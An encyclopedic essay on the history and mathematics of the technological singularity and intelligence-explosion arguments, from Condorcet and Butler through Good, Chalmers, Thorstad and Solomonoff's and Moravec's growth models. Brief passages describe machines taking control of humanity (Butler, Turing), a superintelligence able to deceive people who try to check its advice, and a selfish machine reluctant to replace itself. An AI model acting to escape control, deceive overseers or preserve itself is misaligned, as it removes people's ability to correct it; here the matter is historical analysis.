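# The technological singularity: a history of the claim that machines will surpass humans in everything

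## What the singularity claim says and where it came from

The technological singularity is a supposed point in history at which machine-driven change becomes too fast, or too strange, for past human experience to guide anyone. The boldest form of the claim is that machines will surpass humans in every domain, including science, business, persuasion, the arts and the design of further machines. Proponents disagree about when the singularity will happen, what will cause it and what the word means. Some expect superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Others are thinking of the pace of technology in general, and see thinking machines as one invention among many.

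The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving in the ordinary way, for instance because its value grows without limit nearby. Writers on technology borrowed the term loosely. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reviews models ranging from conceptual sketches to detailed accounts of economic growth.

### Three meanings of one word

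Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), sorted the meanings of "singularity" into three schools of thought in a short essay (2007) on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. He separated each school's modest core claim from its much bolder strong claim.

The school of accelerating change holds that technological change speeds up because new technology helps produce more technology. Change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago. On this view, people are wrong to expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky names the inventor Ray Kurzweil among the advocates.

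The "event horizon" version of the singularity claim is named after the boundary around a black hole past which an outside observer can see nothing. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all technology so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, through AI or through devices that link brains to computers, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. The strong version adds that nobody can predict that future at all. A person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it would move, and the same should be true of predicting anything a superhuman mind does. Yudkowsky credits this view to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. The chess example also shows a weakness in the argument, since a poor player who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still bet sensibly on who will win.

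According to the intelligence explosion argument, intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. People with computer-assisted brains, for example, would probably use their extra ability to design better assistance. For the strong claim, Yudkowsky compares this process to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each event triggers, on average, more than one further event. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 more, a single improvement yields ten in all before the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred. Above the threshold of one, on this view, intelligence rises rapidly until it meets physical limits. Yudkowsky lists the statistician I. J. Good and himself as the advocates, so the classification comes from a party to the dispute.

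Yudkowsky complained that people mixed the three together. He thought the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 and expect smarter-than-human AI to arrive along the way. This means predicting a world run by smarter-than-human minds, which nobody can do if the strong event-horizon view is right. The forecast also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after much faster machines replace human brains as the researchers, which contradicts the strong explosion view. Yudkowsky does not spell out the remaining conflict, between event horizon and explosion, but anyone who says that intelligence will rise rapidly to its physical limits is already making a prediction about what lies past the horizon.

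None of the core claims requires machines to surpass people at everything. Accelerating change could continue without any thinking machine. An intelligence explosion requires machines to surpass people only at improving intelligence, though its advocates expect superiority in other fields to follow. Whether it would follow is a separate question, which talk of "the singularity" tends to obscure.

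### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

The schools also disagree about the shape of the growth curve. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years and about a million after twenty. The quantity is finite in every year, and no date on the curve is special because it doubles each year just as it did the year before.

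In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, the doubling time keeps shrinking. The standard simple example is the equation dx/dt = x², in which x grows at a rate equal to its square. If x is 1 at time 0, then x = 1/(1 − t). Going from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 a quarter, and from 4 to 8 an eighth. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into one unit of time, and x becomes infinite at t = 1. This is a mathematical singularity, a finite time at which a quantity in a model grows without limit. No real quantity can do that, so one that has been growing this way must stop following the model before that date.

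An S-curve starts nearly exponential and then levels off at a ceiling, as a population of bacteria in a dish does when food runs short. With a ceiling of 100, the equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x/100). The table compares the three kinds of growth, all starting from a value of 1 and at almost the same speed. The exponential is dx/dt = x, which doubles about every 0.69 units of time.

| Time | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve with ceiling 100 |
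|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.42 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.67 |
| 5 | 148 | no value | 60 |
| 10 | 22,026 | no value | 99.6 |

At time 1 the exponential and the S-curve differ by less than two per cent, but by time 10 the exponential is more than two hundred times larger. An observer with slightly noisy measurements up to time 1 could not tell which curve the data followed. Many disputes about forecasts are about which curve a trend will follow when the data so far fit both.

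Yudkowsky recalls that the old FAQ of the Extropians, an early group of technological optimists, defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow, which is the inflection point of an S-curve. He objected that this was only a definition, with no reason to expect such a moment and no account of what would follow from it.

Sandberg concluded from the models he reviewed that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. Returns are increasing when doubling what already exists more than doubles the speed at which it grows. For example, lowering the exponent in the hyperbolic equation from 2 to 1.1, just above the value of 1 that gives exponential growth, only delays the point at which x becomes infinite from time 1 to time 10.

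Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is more doubtful. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* he argues that growth towards a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve goes straight up, is harder to achieve than recent models inspired by economics suggest. His reason is the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. The equations above let growth respond to its own results instantly. If each round of improvement instead takes at least a month, because somebody has to build and test something, at most twelve rounds fit into a year. The quantity may be enormous by then, but it is still finite. Ord argues that a true singularity requires the generation time to fall rapidly towards zero.

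He also points to an often overlooked class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date. For example, doubling times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on keep shrinking, but their sum has no limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time. Shrinking doubling times therefore lead to a singularity only if they shrink fast enough.

### Condorcet and the improvement of people

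The idea that growth in intelligence could fuel further growth is older than the computer. Nicolas de Condorcet, a French mathematician and revolutionary who died in prison in 1794, may have originated it, as Prasad (2019) argues forcefully in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*.

His case starts from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose the members of a group judge independently whether a statement is true, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The majority is then more likely to be right than the minority, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

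Prasad reads this as one half of a loop. Better collective judgement improves teaching, which makes each individual more reliable. Better judgement also improves medicine and technology, so the population grows and more people can take part in the judging. Both changes improve collective judgement again. In the *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, which he wrote while in hiding during the Terror, Condorcet argued from history that knowledge was accelerating in this way. He observed that a typical school-leaver of the 1790s could know more mathematics than Newton had. He expected average lifespan to increase for ever, and he hoped that education might in time improve the human body and mind themselves.

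These hopes resemble what people now call transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and limited intelligence. A person can accept either transhumanism or the singularity without the other, because transhumanism is a view about what people should want, while the singularity is a claim about what will happen.

Prasad calls the point that the probability approaches "Condorcet's singularity". The label is generous because a probability cannot exceed 1, and the quantity in the theorem therefore levels off, more like the top of an S-curve than an explosion. The theorem also depends on independent judgement. If a thousand people all copy the same neighbour, their majority is no more likely to be right than that neighbour. Condorcet knew this, and he wanted people to vote by post so that meetings would not create factions. He died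 before he could write the proofs he had promised for his historical argument, but he left an early and clear case for accelerating change, driven by a feedback loop that runs entirely through people.

### Butler's successors to man

The English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, made an early version of the claim about machines in a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. The Christchurch newspaper The Press published it on 13 June 1863, signed "Cellarius". Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years before, and Butler applied its reasoning to machinery. He thought machines had developed from the lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, the largest steamship of the day, far faster than anything in the animal or vegetable kingdoms. He argued that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shaped living things. He concluded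 that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and that in the course of ages human beings would find themselves "the inferior race".

The letter is partly a joke, but Butler explained the mechanism with some care. He thought machines would treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would need people to feed them, repair them and, above all, build more of them. He noted that machinery already helped to produce machinery, but the day when two steam engines might have offspring seemed very remote to him. So in his account people make all the improvements, because each better machine suits them. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if readers found this impossible, it proved that their servitude had already begun.

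In Butler's piece, machines surpass people in power and self-control, and the self-regulating devices that people keep adding to them will one day serve the machines as intellect has served the human race. He gave no date and described no sudden break. According to John Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man*, the piece later went into Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) as the chapter "Book of the Machines".

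### Turing on machines taking control

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, had *Erewhon* in mind when he spoke on BBC radio in 1951. Most of his talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, is about how to educate a machine. Turing proposed to start with a fairly simple one that could learn from experience, and to hand it over to a schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings. The schoolmaster would have two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would store its past choices and their outcomes, look up similar situations when it had to choose again, and use a tape of random digits to vary its behaviour.

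Turing turned to the consequences only at the end, and he did so "for the sake of argument". He said that machine thinking, once started, would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers", because machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel. In another talk, *Can digital computers think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, he was vaguer about the timing. He thought that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

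Historians still disagree about how much irony Turing intended. His argument moves from machines that learn to machines that rule in a few sentences. It hints at self-improvement, since Turing supposed that a highly educated machine would investigate its own rules for making choices and arrive at better ones. Good went further in 1965, suggesting that machines would design better machines, which would in turn design even better ones.

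### Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reported it

The word "singularity" entered this history through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and the early computer. He died on 8 February 1957. His friend Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

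Much later writing relies on this one sentence, which is weak evidence. Ulam gave no date for the conversation, and his wording leaves open which of the two men chose the term. In a letter of 30 December 1957 to Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described the draft of his article as "written in haste" and still uncorrected, though he expected to have time for changes. Prasad writes that von Neumann claimed progress was approaching a mathematical singularity, which is more definite than what Ulam wrote.

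Even the mathematical sense is uncertain. The hyperbola 1/(1 − t) goes to infinity at t = 1, and mathematicians call such a point a pole. Arbitrarily close to an essential singularity, by contrast, a function takes almost every possible value. If the two friends meant the phrase technically, they were thinking more of a future that nobody could calculate than of a quantity rising rapidly. But they may have meant "essential" in its everyday sense.

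Ulam's sentence does not mention machine intelligence. In the obituary, it follows von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science, and it is about technology and the human way of life in general. Ulam mentions computers and automata, on which von Neumann did important work, elsewhere in the article, but does not connect them to the singularity. Vinge, who did more than anyone to attach the word to superhuman minds, quoted Ulam's sentence in *Technological Singularity* and added that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not the creation of a superhuman intellect.

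## I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good developed, over several years, the argument that most defenders of an intelligence explosion still use. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. Good thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so people had to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

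Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the route in more detail. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms. He concluded that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers who managed that could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton" for slightly more. They would then educate the machine, explain its own construction to it and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He bet against machines having a ceiling, but admitted that they might, and that they might never be more than fantastically useful for looking things up.

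The widely quoted version of Good's argument comes from his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper mostly about how brains work. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess how its successors would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

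Good attached the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which Vinge quotes in full in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. This condition is demanding because the machine must already be cooperative before it can explain how to keep it cooperative. By definition it also surpasses people at arguing and deceiving, so they would have trouble checking its advice. Good also called it "more probable than not" that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. The failed prediction is evidence against his judgement of how hard the first machine would be to build, but his argument about what would happen afterwards could still be right.

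### Designing machines and doing everything else

Good's definition is much stronger than his argument needs. It requires a machine to surpass everyone at every intellectual activity, but the argument relies on only one of those activities, designing machines. A machine that beat every engineer at designing machines and could do nothing else would start the same loop, provided that each generation was better at designing machines than the one before.

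Good's argument assumes all-round superiority, which the loop of machines designing better machines does not itself produce. Each new machine might write better sonnets as well as design better machines, but only if the two abilities rise together in machines. In a note printed with the 1962 essay, the editor raised the related possibility that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields, because they could draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, now looks like a poor one, but the doubt applies equally to any work that depends on having lived a human life.

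Good also gave no reason to expect the improvements from one machine to the next to stay large. People design the first ultraintelligent machine, and it designs better than they do, so it can produce a machine better than any they could have produced, including itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, but each improvement could be small.

### Chalmers's three steps

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. The philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that he refused to define the argument's main terms when he presented it in a talk. Chalmers (2010) defined them in *The Singularity*. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that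 human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argues that people will build AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+.

Each step holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. Good had thought of one in 1962, when he remarked that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Chalmers defines defeaters narrowly because the conclusion would be trivially true if anything that prevents a singularity counted as one. He concedes that the boundary is unclear, since a shortage of resources might count either as a defeater or as evidence that the systems never had the capacity. Critics who point to such shortages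 may therefore have refuted the argument or only identified an exception it already allows.

The prediction of AI requires the brain to be a mechanism whose behaviour people can reproduce. Chalmers argues that every other organ appears to be a machine, so with enough knowledge people should be able to simulate the brain closely enough to get the same behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it faster. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers answers that, if this is right, engineers could build machines that use those processes too. Philosophers such as John Searle hold that a perfect imitation might still understand nothing. Chalmers replies that he can measure intelligence by behaviour alone for this argument, because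 a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the support from evolution. Intelligence may evolve on very few planets, but anyone who asks about it must live on one of them, so we can infer little from our own existence about how hard the process is. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers accepted that this raised enough doubt for him to rely mainly on brain simulation.

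That choice makes the step from AI to AI+ harder. Chalmers's argument for this step requires people to produce AI by an "extendible method", one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people can't easily improve it to create greater intelligence. Simulating a brain, the method that best supports the first step, has a similar drawback, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers replies that simulated brains could run on faster hardware or in large groups, and could help to find an extendible method. He considers programming, artificial evolution and machine learning extendible, and companies build today's leading systems with machine learning. The step also requires that human intelligence is not already at a peak with no easy path to greater intelligence.

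To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers defines δ (delta) as the amount by which the first AI+ exceeds its creator in intelligence. In his argument, every later system creates one that is at least δ more intelligent than itself, and enough such steps add up to AI++. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, only 49 generations are needed.

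The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that a more intelligent system is also proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. He needs this to hold only for a certain class of systems and for perhaps a hundred generations. It could still fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if returns diminish, or if more intelligent systems are not necessarily better designers.

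### How much each generation adds

Suppose the first machine has a design ability of 100 on some scale and builds a successor at 110. If each later gain is r times the one before, the level after n generations is 100 + 10(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), or 100 + 10n if r is 1. Returns diminish when r is less than 1.

| Generation | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
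| 2 | 115 | 120 | 121 |
| 5 | 119.4 | 150 | 161 |
| 10 | 119.98 | 200 | 259 |
| 50 | just under 120 | 600 | 11,739 |

With r at 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, as Good's argument requires, but the level never passes 120. With r at 1.1, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on. Each generation is exactly 10 per cent better than the last, and the level passes a hundred times its starting value at generation 49. The middle column has a constant gain, the least that Chalmers's δ allows. Its level also grows without limit, but takes 990 generations to reach a hundred times its starting value.

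The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised the case in the left-hand column in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012), objecting that a series of exponentially shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because every gain has to be at least δ. His reply is logically correct, but it relies on the proportionality thesis for the claim that real machines would gain at least δ every time, and Chalmers says he has no knockdown argument for that.

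Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a process can add less each time and still grow without bound, provided that the gains shrink slowly enough. If the nth gain is 10/n, for example, the gains are 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on, and their total has no upper limit. The machine would need more than 12,000 generations to go from 100 to 200, however, so this growth would look like stagnation to anyone watching.

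A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is anyone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suspects that the proportionality thesis fails here, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and because human brains have limits. Since the parody has the same form as Good's argument, that form alone cannot establish an explosion, and the argument also needs evidence about how designing machines differs from teaching people. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of his 26 commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

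### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level. But he denies that anyone has given good reason to expect them to improve themselves fast enough, for long enough, to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so believing in it requires correspondingly strong evidence.

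Thorstad's demand for evidence is reasonable for both Bostrom's and Chalmers's versions of the argument, but Bostrom's needs much stronger evidence. In the model he published in 2014, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Chalmers's version requires much slower growth. Intelligence that grew by a steady 10 per cent a year would multiply a hundredfold in about 48 years, which still falls within his "decades".

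**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the semiconductor industry kept adding labour and capital while its research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks machines would face the same decline, because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than the researcher. He uses the semiconductor figure against Bostrom, who supposed that improvement gets easier as machines get more intelligent and based this on progress at the rate of Moore's law with roughly constant effort.

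The best reply is that machines could also supply the extra researchers. If better software halves the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the same computers can run twice as many. If the next doubling of efficiency then takes 1.5 times as much research, the larger workforce would finish it in three-quarters of the time. If it takes three times as much, progress would slow down. Thorstad notes that his claim is about how much progress a given amount of research produces, so it leaves open how much research will be done. Whether the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty of progress is an empirical question, and the equations of self-accelerating progress depend on the answer. Ord calls such a process a "labour explosion", because it multiplies researchers without necessarily making any of them more intelligent.

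Bottlenecks could limit how quickly machines improve, because a process runs no faster than its slowest part allows. If nine-tenths of the work of improving a machine can speed up without limit but the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects the slow part to include mining, building factories and generating power. Chalmers would answer that more intelligent systems keep finding new methods, which may avoid the slow part.

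Good's argument works better for software than for anything that needs a physical test. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that search for improvements by testing hypotheses. Intelligence helps an agent choose what to test, but each test takes the same time for every agent. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, as they are in software, and in 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. The gap largely follows from the hundredfold delay that Luuk assumed, so the simulation illustrates Luuk's argument more than it confirms it. Luuk accepts that testing is less of a bottleneck in purely digital work. A machine might therefore improve its own program quickly and still wait years for the results of a drug trial.

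**Physical limits.** Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if designers pack in too many, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad expects any route to better machines to meet similar constraints eventually. Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits, but thinks it would be very surprising if evolution had come close to them. Good had suggested one reason in a 1962 footnote, that the human head may be about as large as it can be without making people top-heavy, a constraint machines don't share. But in the same note he also considered that a brain above a certain size might become impossible to organise, like an overgrown company. Physical limits guarantee that growth stops somewhere, but Chalmers's conclusion depends on how far above human level that point lies, which nobody has shown.

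**Intelligence lags behind hardware.** The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and modelling oil reservoirs. If intelligence behaves the same way, its exponential growth would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

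Whether growth counts as linear depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. A program that gains 400 points each decade improves linearly in rating, while its odds against a fixed opponent rise tenfold each decade. Chalmers had already noted that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to scales that fit ordinary judgements about who is more intelligent. This answers the arithmetical objection, but defenders still have to meet Thorstad's more important demand and show that higher scores on their chosen scale bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design machines.

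Chalmers offered one piece of evidence for that thesis. He wrote that a fairly small gap in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad answers that a single case from the dawn of computing, when easy discoveries remained to be made, cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He also thinks the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was and far worse at designing such systems. If Chalmers restated the case in terms of design ability alone, Thorstad replies, it would not be obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. This is the most damaging of Thorstad's criticisms because it removes the main historical support for the thesis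 the argument depends on, though it does not show that the thesis is false. Small cases of AI helping to build AI, which hardly existed when Chalmers wrote, are a more direct test.

### What "intelligence" measures when it explodes

Thorstad set aside the meaning of intelligence, but the computer scientist Marcus Hutter examined it in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He asked what it could mean for intelligence to explode, and argued for separating an explosion of intelligence from an explosion of speed. A machine running at a thousand times human speed does almost three years of human thinking in a day, but it may have no thought that a person could not have had. Chalmers had stipulated in 2010 that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence. In 2012 he conceded to Hutter that the line is hard to draw, since a being that did the work of the Manhattan Project in one second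 would seem far beyond us. He suggested distinguishing faster running from better algorithms, and leaving which of them raises "intelligence" as a matter of definition.

The calculation above shows how much can depend on such decisions. In the right-hand column, the level rises from 100 to 11,739 over fifty generations. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the same machines rise from 2 to about 4.07 in equal steps. The growth now looks steady instead of explosive, although changing the scale does not change what any machine can do.

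*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises objections by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, including that believers in a singularity tend to treat the human level as a critical threshold for no good reason. Chalmers's version of the argument does not depend on that threshold. He allows that the loop could in principle begin with a system well below human level if it were good enough at improving itself, although he knows of no clear example.

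He avoids the measurement problem by replacing intelligence with two abilities, G and H. G is any ability that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more still. Programming might be one. H is an ability that people care about, such as doing science, and it has to rise when G rises enough. If both conditions hold and no defeater intervenes, G explodes and H does too as a result.

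In this version, the claim that machines will exceed humans in every domain requires a link from G to every H on the list, in addition to the loop. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for science than for happiness, and he suspects that some measures of intelligence correlate better with a capacity to calculate than with a capacity for wisdom. Abilities that are correlated in people may also be uncorrelated in machines. He allows that G need not bring H directly, as long as it brings the ability to create systems that have H. For example, a superb designer that cannot compose might still build a machine that can, if the designer has some way to tell when the music is good.

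## Models in which computers speed up their own progress

I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion without working out how fast it would go. Twenty years later Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, put the feedback loop into equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). He listed six milestones that AI still had to reach. The first was a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take 1 to 50 years. He then expected a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, one that could read almost any English text, and, a few years later, one with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science. The last two milestones were a machine as capable as the whole community of computer scientists and one many times as capable, and his equations cover the step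 between them.

### Solomonoff's route to infinity

The idea is easiest to see in the simplified version that Toby Ord gives in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Moore's law has doubled the speed of computers at regular intervals because people kept doing research on chips. Suppose computers do that research instead. Each time their speed doubles, the research also goes twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and the total is

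2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The sum never passes four years, because the time left always equals the length of the latest doubling. Infinitely many doublings fit into those four years, and at the end of them speed is infinite. The model becomes impractical much earlier, because the tenth doubling would have to take about 34 hours and the twentieth two minutes, including the time to design, manufacture and install the new chips.

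In Solomonoff's own model, money buys artificial researchers. He wrote c for the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with the human community as 1. He wrote x for the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and R for the rate of spending on artificial researchers. The model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community grows faster as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the price of computing falls faster as the community grows. Solomonoff set the constant A at 0.1733 so that the price halves every four years when the community's size, c, is 1 and every two years when c is 2. Together the equations give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. The c² term makes the growth hyperbolic, and c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R.

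Solomonoff calculated that his model would reach infinity in 4.62 years if a year's spending could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the entire human community (R = 1). With a tenth of that budget it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. Solving the equation exactly gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier. Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long because the price of computing keeps falling.

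Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, his figure for the whole community, would have cost 100 billion dollars. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about 100 million dollars in 2025, and spending ten million dollars a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" some 11 years later. He did not believe in a literal infinity, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He claimed only that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He had the least trust in the model's assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Prices had fallen only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and for technologies nobody had yet discovered he could offer only "a faith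 based on performance of the past".

The model also assumes that a given amount of research always brings the same percentage improvement. The semiconductor industry's record, which Thorstad used against Bostrom, contradicts this. A singularity can still occur if research gets harder. If each doubling of speed takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the doublings take 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … years, which adds up to eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much work as the one before, every doubling takes two years and growth is only exponential. Solomonoff suspected that the model instead underestimated progress. In an afterthought he argued that a machine with n times the capacity would do much more than n times as much science, because its parts could share ideas far more fully than human colleagues can.

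### Moravec's equations and Kurzweil's alternative

Better chips already help engineers design better chips, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes, so a weak form of Solomonoff's loop has existed for decades. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote equations for this case, in which people and computers both contribute, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers, and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = exp(W). For example, a better algorithm might halve the computation that a task needs, and a better circuit might double the number of gates in a given space. Together they would make the computer four times as effective.

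If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady rate, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers alone add to it, at a rate proportional to their speed, V = −1/t, which becomes infinite at t = 0. In the mixed case, which Moravec considered the most realistic, people keep contributing at a steady rate and computers gradually overtake them. This gives dW/dt = 1 + V, whose solution is V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1). The table shows this solution in years, assuming that people working alone would double computer speed every two years.

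| Time before the singularity | Speed compared with human work alone |
|---|---|
| 14 years | 1.007 times |
| 9 years | 1.05 times |
| 3 years | 1.6 times |
| 3½ months | 10.5 times |
| 10 days | 100 times |

Anyone who measured computer speeds fourteen years before the singularity would find ordinary exponential growth, to within one per cent.

Moravec thought it "surely too optimistic" to assume that computing power grows exponentially with knowledge (V = exp(W)), since new knowledge makes some of the old obsolete and searching through it all takes computing power. He was surprised by how far he could weaken this assumption and still get a singularity. One still occurs if total computing power grows with the square of knowledge (V = W²), as it would if both the speed of each computer and the number of computers rose in proportion to knowledge. If total computing power grows only in proportion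 to knowledge (V = W), the result is exponential growth without a singularity.

Four years later, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) looked for the boundary between the two. He showed that an exponent of (n + 1)/n in the growth equation puts the singularity at time n, so any exponent above 1 eventually produces a singularity. He then tried dx/dt = x(1 + log x), whose right-hand side rises more slowly than any power of x with an exponent above 1. The solution, exp(exp(t) − 1), is a double exponential that grows enormously fast but is finite at every date. When he squared the factor containing the logarithm, the singularity returned at time 1.

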